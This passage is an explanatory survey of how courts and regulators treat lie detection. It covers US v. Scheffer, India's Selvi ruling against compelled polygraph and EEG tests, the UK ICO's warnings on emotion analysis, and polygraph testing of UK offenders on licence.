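In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court considered an airman's claim that a military rule banning all polygraph evidence violated his constitutional right to present a defence. During a polygraph test, Edward Scheffer had denied using drugs, and the Air Force examiner saw no sign of deception. A urine test then showed methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not knowingly taken the drug, and he wanted to use the polygraph result to support his defence.

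The Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that "there is simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable", and all eight justices in the majority accepted this as a sufficient reason for the ban. Only four accepted his further argument that such evidence would intrude on the jury's task of deciding whom to believe. The case did not raise questions of self-incrimination or consent, since Scheffer had agreed to the test and wanted the court to see the result.

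Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, partly because courts admit other kinds of evidence that may be no more reliable. His objection has some merit. The polygraph in the National Research Council's spy example has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 84 percent, so an innocent person is about four times as likely to pass as a guilty one (0.84/0.20 = 4.2). A pass would therefore cut the odds of guilt to about a quarter of what they were, which could matter in a close case. But Scheffer's urine test had already greatly raised the odds that he was guilty, and a jury might treat a pass as proof of innocence.

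Stevens also pointed out that the government relied heavily on polygraphs to screen its own staff. The majority answered that such uses had less severe consequences than a criminal trial. That is true of many of these uses, although a failed screening test can end a career. The decision allows courts to exclude polygraph evidence but does not require them to. New Mexico courts, for example, generally admit it under certain conditions.

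#### Selvi v. State of Karnataka

India's Supreme Court ruled on the forced testing of suspects in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010). Police had been giving suspects polygraph tests, EEG tests meant to show whether they recognized details of a crime, and interviews under sedative drugs, sometimes against their will. In 2008, a court in Pune had convicted a woman of murder partly on the basis of an EEG test.

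India's Supreme Court ruled that nobody may be forced to undergo tests such as a polygraph or EEG, mainly because of the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Police may take a suspect's fingerprints or blood because these are physical evidence. The judges held that a polygraph or EEG result is different because the examiner uses the body's responses to learn what the suspect knows. A compelled test therefore resembles a compelled answer, even if the suspect stays silent. The judges also held that compulsion violated personal liberty, including mental privacy.

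This argument depends on what someone infers from a bodily signal, not on the sensor that records it. A doctor who records a suspect's pulse to check for heart disease learns nothing about the crime, but an examiner may use the same recording as a substitute for testimony.

The judges reviewed the tests' errors at length, and those errors weakened the state's claim that compelling suspects to take the tests served the public interest. But greater accuracy would not have made compulsion lawful, because a perfect EEG test would extract a suspect's knowledge more effectively and so make the self-incrimination problem worse.

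Suspects may still volunteer for a test, with safeguards that include access to a lawyer and consent before a magistrate. The result is still inadmissible, because people do not consciously control their responses during the test. Police may use evidence that a voluntary test leads them to find. For example, if a suspect's responses led police to a buried knife, a court could consider the knife, since its value as evidence does not depend on the test's accuracy.

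### The United Kingdom

The UK has no specific ban on emotion recognition at work. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations in October 2022 against relying on "emotion analysis" of signals such as gaze, facial movements, heartbeat and skin moisture. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said these technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever." The ICO said it had not seen any emotion analysis technology that met data protection requirements, and that errors could lead to discrimination.

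The warning was therefore based mainly on concerns about accuracy, unlike California's ban, so a more accurate system might be acceptable. The warning created no new offence, so an employer who ignored it would break the law only by violating existing data protection rules.

Later guidance has mostly covered related subjects. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the ICO tells employers to have a lawful basis and use the least intrusive means. Its 2023 report on neurotechnology warns that systems trained on a narrow group of people could discriminate against others, including neurodivergent people. Its 2024 guidance on biometric data covers identifying people, not inferring their emotions.

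#### Polygraphs for offenders on licence

The UK accepts the polygraph for one limited purpose, which is testing some offenders after their release from prison. Under the Offender Management Act 2007, probation services in England and Wales can require some sexual offenders to take regular tests. The government made this a national programme for high-risk sexual offenders in 2014, and laws passed in 2021 extended testing to some terrorist and domestic abuse offenders.

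An examiner might ask a man whether he has had unsupervised contact with children, which his licence forbids. Prosecutors cannot use his answers or bodily reactions as evidence against him in a criminal trial, and probation officers cannot return him to prison just for failing the test. Probation officers can return him to prison if he admits breaking his licence conditions or refuses to take the test. They can also pass information to the police, who may look for other evidence.

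The main evidence for the programme concerns what offenders disclose. Gannon and colleagues evaluated a pilot for the Ministry of Justice in 2012, comparing 332 offenders who faced testing with 303 under ordinary supervision. About 77 percent of the tested group disclosed something relevant to their treatment or supervision, compared with 51 percent of the others. Part of the gap may have other causes, because the study did not assign offenders to the groups at random and its figures came from probation officers who knew which offenders faced tests. Still, the difference is large, and it is plausible that people admit more when they expect a machine to detect their lies.

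Such admissions are useful even if the polygraph detects lies poorly, because probation officers can check them. But an offender who learns how often the test is wrong may stop admitting things. A pass is also riskier than a failure in this setting. If an officer relaxes supervision because a dangerous offender has passed, the legal safeguards won't correct the mistake, because they only protect offenders from false positives.
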